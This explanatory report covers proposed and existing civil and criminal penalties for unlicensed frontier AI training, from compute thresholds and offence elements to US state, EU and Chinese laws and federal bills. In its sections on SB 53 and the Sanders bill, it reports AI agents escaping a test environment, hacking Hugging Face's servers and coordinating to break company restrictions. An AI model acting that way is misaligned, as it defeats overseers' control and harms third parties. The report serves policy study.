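# Domestic criminal and civil penalties for unlicensed frontier AI training

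## What punishing unlicensed AI training would involve

Unlicensed frontier AI training means training a very large AI model without legally required permission, or during a legal pause. "Frontier" models are the most capable models of the day. During training, a developer runs huge quantities of data through a model and adjusts the numbers inside it until it performs well. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to limit the size of such training because they expect that models past a certain capability could escape human control or help people make weapons. Such a limit needs penalties, which could be civil (a fine without a conviction) or criminal (a conviction, perhaps with prison), and could fall on a company, the people who run it, or both.

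### Why a treaty needs a national law

Much of the discussion concerns an international agreement, since a country that restrained only its own developers might lose ground to others. But treaties bind states, so if two governments promise each other that nobody on their territory will train a model above some size, a breach is a matter between the governments, which can protest, retaliate or withdraw. The promise puts no duty on the companies that own the chips or the engineers who start the training runs.

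An implementing law closes this gap. It is a national statute that turns the treaty promise into rules for people and firms. In the Netherlands a ratified treaty can take effect in the courts directly, while in the United Kingdom it changes nothing in domestic law until Parliament legislates. This difference matters less for crimes, because courts in most legal systems will convict only under a rule that defined the offence and its punishment beforehand, and treaties seldom fix a sentence. A prosecutor could not draft a charge from the words "each party shall prohibit training above the limit" alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this by requiring every member state to pass its own penal legislation.

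The legislature also has to decide which agency issues licences, who may inspect a data centre, and whether the law applies to acts its citizens and companies commit abroad, which lawyers call extraterritorial jurisdiction. Jurisdiction abroad matters because a developer can rent chips in another country over the internet. Each legislature writes its own penalties, so under the same treaty one state could impose prison terms and another a fine that a large developer would hardly notice.

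### Training compute and the threshold

A law against large training runs needs a measure of size. Most proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would be the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by twenty-six zeros. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty, licence requirement or ban applies.

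To find out whether a run crosses a threshold, one multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by the time they work. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can in theory perform about 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format that developers often use for training. Real runs lose more than half of that while chips wait for data or for one another. Meta got between 380 and 430 trillion out of each chip when it trained the largest Llama 3 model, so 400 trillion, or 4×10^14, is a fair working figure:

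10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

At $3.38 an hour, a median rental price from August 2026, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $235 million, and a run of 10^25 costs about $23.5 million. EconoTimes, in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), reported that price for actual transactions in mid-October and $3.53 for advertised rates. At those prices, the 10^26 run would cost between $190 million and $245 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. This is a modest sum for a leading developer. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimated that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

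By the same arithmetic, a cluster of 20,000 such chips performs about 6.9×10^23 operations a day, so it passes 10^25 operations on day 15 and 10^26 on day 145. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the starting date could not be so exact, because the run would cross 10^26 on day 135 at the higher of Meta's two speeds and on day 153 at the lower. For more than two weeks, the inspector would need the developer's logs to tell whether the developer had broken the law.

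Drafters must also decide which operations count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, and leave out test runs and later refinement. The European Union's AI Act counts all operations meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of synthetic data. Suppose a law requires a licence at 10^26 operations, and an unlicensed developer uses 9×10^25 on the final pre-training run and 2×10^25 on the rest. The model is under the threshold if only the final run counts, but the European method gives a total of 1.1×10^26, so someone may have committed a crime. Number formats are a smaller problem. An H100 chip performs about twice as many operations a second in an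 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, and a simple count treats the less precise operations the same as the more precise ones.

Compute's main advantage for criminal law is that developers can estimate it before training begins, so they can find out in advance whether they need a licence. Its weakness is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in two and a half years.

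The recent pace may well be quicker. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish warned that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models, and said Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN wrote that the disclosed totals include the training that follows pre-training, and thought the news very bad for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the wording leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Nesov reckoned that if one of them took 3×10^26 operations, newer methods might bring an equally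 capable model down to about 10^26, which is still a large run.

A legislature can lower the compute threshold, but each reduction criminalises work that was lawful and extends the law to people who could not have afforded a run above the old threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. A penal statute could follow that advice by punishing the lack of a licence and letting an agency change the threshold by regulation, with notice.

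Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026) discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a basis for voluntary limits among developers. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so it reflects algorithmic gains that a count of operations does not. Kaplan points out that it does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. A developer can forecast loss but learns the actual figure only as the run proceeds, which makes loss an awkward threshold for criminal liability.

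### The parts of the offence

A simple version of the offence might read: "A person who knowingly trains an AI model using more than 10^26 operations, without a licence under this Act, commits an offence." This sets out a prohibited act (training), a threshold, the lack of a licence, a mental element ("knowingly") and who is liable.

The word "trains" doesn't specify when the offence occurs. If a run is criminal only once it has passed the threshold, the police can't act against the 20,000-chip cluster until day 145, when the developer already has nearly everything it wanted. Legislators could address this by also punishing attempts, or by making it an offence to start a run that the developer plans to take past the threshold.

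In most statutes, "a person" includes a company, so courts need a rule for deciding whose state of mind counts as the company's. American federal courts generally hold a company responsible for what employees do within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, while English law has traditionally looked to senior people. Individuals may also be liable, such as the chief executive who approved the budget, the head of training, or the engineer who ran the training, and so perhaps may a cloud provider that knew what its customer was doing. Under the US responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict a manager of certain violations the manager had the power to prevent, even if the manager took no part in them.

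Which of these people a court can convict depends on the mental element of the offence. For example, an unlicensed developer might plan a 120-day run on the 20,000 chips, be disappointed with the result, and add a month.

| Mental element | What the prosecutor has to prove | Who would be guilty after the extra month |
|---|---|---|
| Wilfulness | The accused knew the facts and knew that the conduct was unlawful | A head of training who had read the licence rule and extended the run anyway |
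| Knowledge | The accused knew the facts; ignorance of the law is usually no defence | A head of training who watched the count pass 10^26 with no licence, but had never heard of the rule |
| Recklessness | The accused saw a serious risk and took it | A manager who suspected that the extra month would cross the line and did not check |
| Negligence | A reasonable person in the same job would have seen the risk | A manager who never thought to keep a count |
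| Strict liability | Only that the prohibited act took place | Whoever the statute makes responsible for the run |

A strict requirement to prove knowledge or intent protects people who make honest mistakes, but it also gives executives a reason to avoid checking the compute count. American courts partly address this by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. Knowledge is also easier to prove in training than in many regulated activities, because booking 69 million chip-hours is a deliberate act and someone will have written a plan. Honest mistakes are more likely in borderline cases, such as when a developer misreads the rule on synthetic data or fine-tunes another company's model without knowing how much compute went into it.

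### Sanctions

Fines are the obvious sanction, and legislators can cap them at a fixed sum or, as in some existing AI laws, at a share of turnover. The choice matters when a training run costs $235 million, because a developer could treat a fine capped at $1 million as a small surcharge. A daily penalty, which grows for as long as the breach lasts, suits training because a run takes weeks or months and can be stopped partway.

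Prison applies only to individuals, and a company cannot serve the term for its staff, though it might pay their fines. An industry ban is milder and keeps a person from managing or working for an AI developer. Losing a licence is a serious threat to a company with other licensed models, but not to a developer that never had a licence. The most severe penalty for a company is dissolution, which forcibly ends its legal existence. The Office of Senator Sanders, in its *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, calls this the "corporate death penalty" and pairs it with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. A court would also have to deal with the dissolved company's chips, staff and perhaps a finished model, because someone else could take them over.

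An injunction, or court order to stop, may be the most useful tool on the list, although it is not a punishment. A judge can grant one before the training run reaches the threshold, and can fine or jail people who ignore it. Fines and prison terms for the training itself come afterward, when the trained model is already a file that people can copy.

### Civil and criminal penalties

Legislators use civil penalties mainly to secure compliance and to remove the profit from a breach. A criminal conviction also expresses condemnation, and only a conviction allows prison as a punishment. Because the consequences are graver, prosecutors in the United States and England must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while an agency bringing a civil case usually needs to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true.

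For the 20,000-chip cluster, an inspector's best estimate on day 147, based on the chip count and the calendar, is about 1.02×10^26 operations, with a plausible range of 9.7×10^25 to 1.09×10^26. That might be enough for a civil penalty at a 10^26 threshold. A prosecutor bringing criminal charges would want the developer's logs, and would probably also have to prove what particular people knew.

Criminal defendants have stronger procedural rights than civil defendants, including the right to silence and, in common-law countries, often a jury. A legislature cannot always avoid granting these rights by calling a harsh penalty civil. Since *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights has considered the nature of the offence and the severity of the punishment, not only the label. Many statutes therefore allow civil fines for carelessness and prosecution for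 deliberate breaches.

### The law in December 2026

US federal law does not require a general licence to train AI models, so training without one is not an offence. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to certain models. Under section 3(c), those provisions cannot be read to authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models, although Congress could still create one. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, described the arrangement as de facto licensing and noted that the administration had not published the framework. The arrangement may put pressure on developers, but a prosecutor could hardly charge anyone with breaking an unpublished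 rule.

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, but these cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The European Union's compute threshold likewise triggers duties such as evaluation and incident monitoring, but a developer that crosses it doesn't need prior permission to train.

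The answer is less certain for the rest of the world. There is no reported case anywhere of a person being punished for training a model without permission, but some country's laws could still contain an offence that has never been used. A government with broad national-security powers could also stop a training run, or punish the people behind it, under a law that never mentions training.

Evidence about how such penalties would work therefore has to come from elsewhere. Bills and draft treaties show what legislators might write, but not how courts would apply it. States have already passed criminal laws to carry out treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons, but those laws ban physical objects or materials rather than an amount of computation. Export-control cases show what fines technology companies have received, and prosecutions of executives and scientists show which individuals end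 up in court. Research on deterrence tests whether firms change their behaviour when penalties rise, though mostly in industries where firms gain less by cheating than they would from a lead in AI. Governments have also been unwilling to enforce prohibitions they had already enacted, which could easily happen again if a state regards its best AI developer as a national asset.

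## Penalties in the AI laws already in force

AI laws so far mainly penalize missing reports, false statements and poor risk management. A legislature that wanted to require licences would probably start from the definitions in these laws, and might well assign licensing to the officials who already oversee the same companies.

Two of the state laws in the table do not take effect until 1 January 2027, and in 2025 President Trump revoked the federal order in the last row.

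| Law | Coverage | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; fines only for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | California's definition of a covered model; most duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General, and a new state office for some provisions | From January 2027 |
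| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier models; most duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 operations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission | Fines since August 2026 |
| China, generative AI measures | Public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people; no compute threshold | Suspension of the service; small fines under related rules | Cyberspace regulators | Since August 2023 |
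| US Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10^26 operations, and large computing clusters | $10,000 and a year in prison under the Defense Production Act | Federal prosecutors | October 2023 to January 2025 |

### California

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so later training can push a developer over the threshold. The Act does not mention synthetic data, so whether the operations spent on it count is open to argument.

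A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has started training one and intends to use that much compute. The Act therefore covers the 20,000-chip cluster from the first day of its run rather than from day 145. A licensing statute could use the same definition.

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and must send the Office summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally.

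The fine depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. At the rental price used earlier, 20,000 chips cost about $67,600 an hour, so the maximum fine would cover roughly 15 hours of computing. Fines for several violations could add up to much more. Research on other industries bears on whether sums of this size deter companies.

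SB 53's penalty clause covers only developers above the revenue threshold. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors and no sales could do a 10^26-operation training run, ignore its reporting duties, and owe no penalty under this clause. The legislature meant to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but a licensing law with the same exemption would also exempt a well-funded newcomer. SB 53 also does not make directors or managers liable for the company's violations.

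As early as February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the Act when it released its GPT-5.3 Codex model. OpenAI disputed the allegation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, commented on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is" (Fortune, 2026), since a developer chooses its own safety plan and then has to follow it and be honest about it.

In a more serious incident in July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident suggests why. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and property damage counts only as part of a catastrophe costing more than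 a billion dollars. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the Act, asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part in the case, because unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches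 of other statutes. The older laws also offer stronger remedies than SB 53, which provides only for fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

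This complaint may be the closest any government has come to suing a developer over how it trains models. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out safeguards while experimenting with and training its models. But the alleged wrongs are danger to the public and deception, neither of which depends on the size of the training run. The state named two OpenAI entities as defendants, along with 100 placeholders for parties it may identify later. In a separate civil suit over harm to users, the Florida Attorney General's Office went further and named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. A state can therefore sue an executive under general law even where the AI statutes do not mention executives, though neither state has yet won its case.

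### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

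New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The Attorney General can sue large developers that fail to report or that make false statements, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that private citizens cannot. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the Act exempts academic research and covers only models developed or operated in New York.

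The more useful part for a future licensing regime is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which large developers will fund through assessments. The office can make rules, and Davis Polk, another law firm, expects it to enforce some provisions itself. It will need to identify the large developers to bill them. Its rules might eventually require developers to have a current filing to operate in the state, but that would not be a licence unless the office could refuse the filing.

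Illinois followed in early July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Latham & Watkins, the fines match New York's, and only the Attorney General can bring a case. Large developers must also pay for an annual independent audit of whether they comply with their safety frameworks, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit requirement as the main difference from the other two states' laws. An auditor with access to a developer's records could also check its compute total if a legislature required it.

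### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began on schedule on 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

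The percentage sets the maximum fine once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, well above the $235 million cost of a training run of 10^26 operations. No US state law allows a fine close to this size. The Act requires proof that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a careless company can be liable even if it did not know it was in breach. The provider, normally a company, pays the fines, and its executives are not liable for them.

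Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the compute used in training, and the AI Office can ask for it. The Act exempts free and open-source models from this duty unless they pose "systemic risk". As adopted, it presumes such a risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the notice could arrive while the model is still in training.

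The Commission can't refuse permission in response, however. It can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the market, but the Act exempts research and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. A company that trained a very large model and kept it in-house might argue that the Act did not apply at all.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. By December 2026 the Commission had held them for four months, too short for a contested fine to have gone through the EU's courts.

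### China's filing system

China regulates public AI services rather than training runs. A company has to file with its provincial cyberspace regulator if it offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. It must also file its algorithms with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cybersecurity 2026*. These requirements do not depend on compute or revenue. The rules do not cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer could train a model of any size for its own use without filing.

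For public services, China's filing system is closer to a permit than anything in the American or European laws, because providers must first carry out a safety assessment and regulators review the service before accepting the filing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 services that completed the national filing between April 2024 and the end of 2025, along with 435 registered applications, many of which build on a model already on file.

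The penalties in China's AI rules are modest on paper. Under the measures on generative AI, regulators apply the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws contain no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The separate rules on algorithms allow fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000). Suspension is a greater threat than these fines to a company that depends on its service for income.

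Regulators apply these measures without going to court first. In March 2026 the internet regulator in Wuxi summoned a company that had neither registered its application nor carried out the safety assessment, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026). A month later, regulators punished three platforms for failing to label AI-generated content and penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). Both are small cases about consumer products, but the second shows Chinese regulators holding staff personally responsible for breaches of AI rules.

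### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly had a federal duty that applied to training itself. In October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful models. The interim threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to disclose training that was planned or under way, how they protected it from theft, and who held the finished model. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains. An agency with both sets of reports could have compared a developer's account of its training with the chips available to the developer.

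The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry and gather information for national defence. Under the Act, a person who wilfully fails to supply required information can face up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, although general federal sentencing law allows larger fines. The penalty could in principle have applied to executives as well as companies. But it was for withholding information about a training run, so a company that reported honestly could go ahead with a run of any size.

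BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, before BIS had made the rule final. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the order's successor, Executive Order 14409, contains no penalty for a developer that opts out of its voluntary reviews.

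### What a licensing law could reuse

The definitions are the easiest part to carry over. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the Act will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both matter more for a criminal offence, because prosecutors must prove their case and the accused must have had fair warning.

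The registers would be less complete than they look. The US state laws concentrate on companies with high revenue, and China's filings concern public services. More fundamentally, SB 53 requires a model's transparency report to include its release date and the languages it supports, but not its training compute. California could receive every document the Act requires and still not know how large a training run had been. The European documentation and the revoked American order are better templates for disclosing compute.

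Staff with relevant experience would take longer to build up. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as an example of a "trust but verify" approach. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while officials check their claims. A licensing agency would have to reach its own judgement before training began. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, even for the present system.

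Insiders could fill some of the gap, but SB 53's special protections for employees who report violations to the Attorney General cover only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer outside those roles who noticed that a run had passed its licensed limit would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

None of these laws gives officials grounds to refuse a training run or makes it a crime to proceed without approval. California came closer in 2024 with SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers to have a safety protocol and the means for a full shutdown before training began. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, it would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the training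 compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $23.5 million and $70.5 million on a $235 million run. The weaker law that California did pass does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and some bills in Congress would override state AI laws altogether.

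## Bills and draft treaties that would make unlicensed training an offence

Members of Congress have proposed bills that go much further than existing law. The broadest would halt training above 10^25 operations, permanently ban some kinds of AI and send offenders to prison for up to 20 years. Others would let officials stop a particular model, or fine developers that refuse to have their models tested. None had become law by December 2026, so it is unclear how judges would interpret them or whether developers would comply.

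### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced a bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, a term that usually means AI far more capable than people. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the bill's text covers AI that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, as well as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

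Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had set a lower threshold. A system qualified if it could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Suppose a model equals a good professional at programming, law and mathematics but manages long projects badly. Under the summary, a prosecutor could argue that it matched people across a broad range of tasks, but under the introduced text, the prosecutor would have to show that it beat them in most domains, and the two sides would first have to agree on what the domains are.

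A second, much broader prohibition applies to any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, as Del Schlangen explains in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill lists six such characteristics, and a system needs only one to be covered. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

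No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and deployment includes use inside the developer's own company. The ban on possession would make prosecutions easier in one respect, because the government would not have to reconstruct a training run from logs. It could charge whoever holds the finished file, including a company that bought the model or a university that downloaded it. The ban would also cover models trained before the law existed. Punishing someone for keeping something banned after a law takes effect is generally not retroactive, but owners would need time to delete or surrender their models. The ban on funding could apply to investors and parent companies, and perhaps to a cloud provider that supplies computing in return for shares.

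The bill's compute threshold belongs to a separate provision, a temporary pause on advanced AI. Stan found the figure in the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which defines advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 operations or more. A run at that threshold would cost about $23.5 million at the rental price used earlier. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This end point is awkward for a criminal law because people can disagree about whether a department is fully staffed or its rules are clear, and a developer needs to know whether starting a run on a given day is a crime. An official notice ending the pause would settle the matter. A president who disliked the new department could also prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty.

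After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Developers would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call. Training without a charter is the closest thing in these bills to the licensing offence outlined at the start of this report.

The federal charter also matters for dissolution, the "corporate death penalty" that the sponsors want for companies. According to MeriTalk, this penalty would include cancelling a company's charter. Most American companies are chartered by a state such as Delaware, so a federal charter would give the federal government one it could revoke itself. When the sponsors announced their plan, Sanders's office did not explain how the punishment would work or whether the company's assets would be liquidated, according to The Daily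 Wire's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With Corporate Death Penalty*. Deterrence research would need to address whether companies would believe that a government would dissolve a leading developer.

The bill would punish individuals with industry bans as well as prison. The maximum sentence of 20 years would apply "in some cases" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). The sponsors compare that maximum to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to their summary, the penalties would also apply to people who attempt to violate or circumvent the prohibitions, so someone could be arrested before a training run reached the threshold.

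The mental element is recklessness, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the accused intended the violation or knew for certain that it was happening. The sponsors' account of recent incidents suggests why they chose this standard. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. If the offence required knowledge, a company that monitored its models less closely would be harder to convict.

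### Emergency orders and other federal bills

The other bills concentrate on dangerous incidents and on testing. Only one of them gives officials power over training.

| Bill | Models covered | Power over training | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 operations for the pause; any system with a banned trait | Pause, then a charter requirement | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution |
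| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 operations | Orders suspending development of a named model | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
| AI Kill Switch Act | About $100 million of computing | None | Up to $20 million a day |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Above 10^26 operations | None | At least $1 million a day |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would let developers train models of any size without permission. But section 8 would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single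 incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons, a serious unsupervised act such as a cyberattack, or a model evading control.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent. The order would last up to 45 days, and the developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding.

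An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew of the order and helped to defy it. A cloud provider that kept the chips running after seeing the order could therefore be liable. The order would also normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by copying the model's abilities into a new one.

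A developer that disobeys an order could be fined $10 million a day. If the Secretary ordered the 20,000-chip cluster to stop on day 100 and the developer kept training until it passed 10^26 operations on day 145, the fines could reach $450 million, nearly twice the cost of the entire run. But Anthropic reportedly spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, and for a developer spending that much, $10 million is about 9% of a day's spending. A rich developer that expected a decisive lead from the finished model might keep training and pay the fines.

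Prison terms are harder than fines to treat as a business expense. A person who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs or induces someone else to do so, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This covers both an executive who gives the instruction and the engineer who carries it out. Wilfulness is usually hard to prove, but it should be easier here because the government would already have served a document naming the model and describing what had to stop.

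The FRONTIER Act's limits on judicial review could cause trouble in a criminal case. No court could review a provisional order until a final order had followed, except to hear a claim that the Act was unconstitutional. If the provisional order lapsed without a final order, a court might never decide whether the Secretary had been right to issue it, yet someone could go to prison for breaking it. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat dealers for violating wartime price controls, although they could not challenge the controls at trial. However, the dealers had another way to challenge the controls in court, which a defendant charged with breaking a lapsed provisional order might not have.

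The definitions also leave some doubt about when the power begins. A "frontier developer" includes a company that has "initiated" training a frontier model, which suggests that the Secretary could act early in a run. But a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so the developer of the 20,000-chip cluster could argue that no such model exists until day 145. Congress could avoid this problem by borrowing the wording of California's SB 53, which refers to the amount of compute a developer intends to use.

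The Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including any requirement related to catastrophic risk that developers obtain approval as a condition of training. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause is aimed at. If the Act passed, California could not turn SB 53 into a licensing law, and the Act would not create a federal licence instead.

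The AI Kill Switch Act would impose the largest daily fine but would not regulate training. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed it days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI would need the technical ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. The triggers for an order include at least 10 deaths, $100 million in economic damage, a loss of control, or an AI's attempt to conceal its capabilities or evade shutdown.

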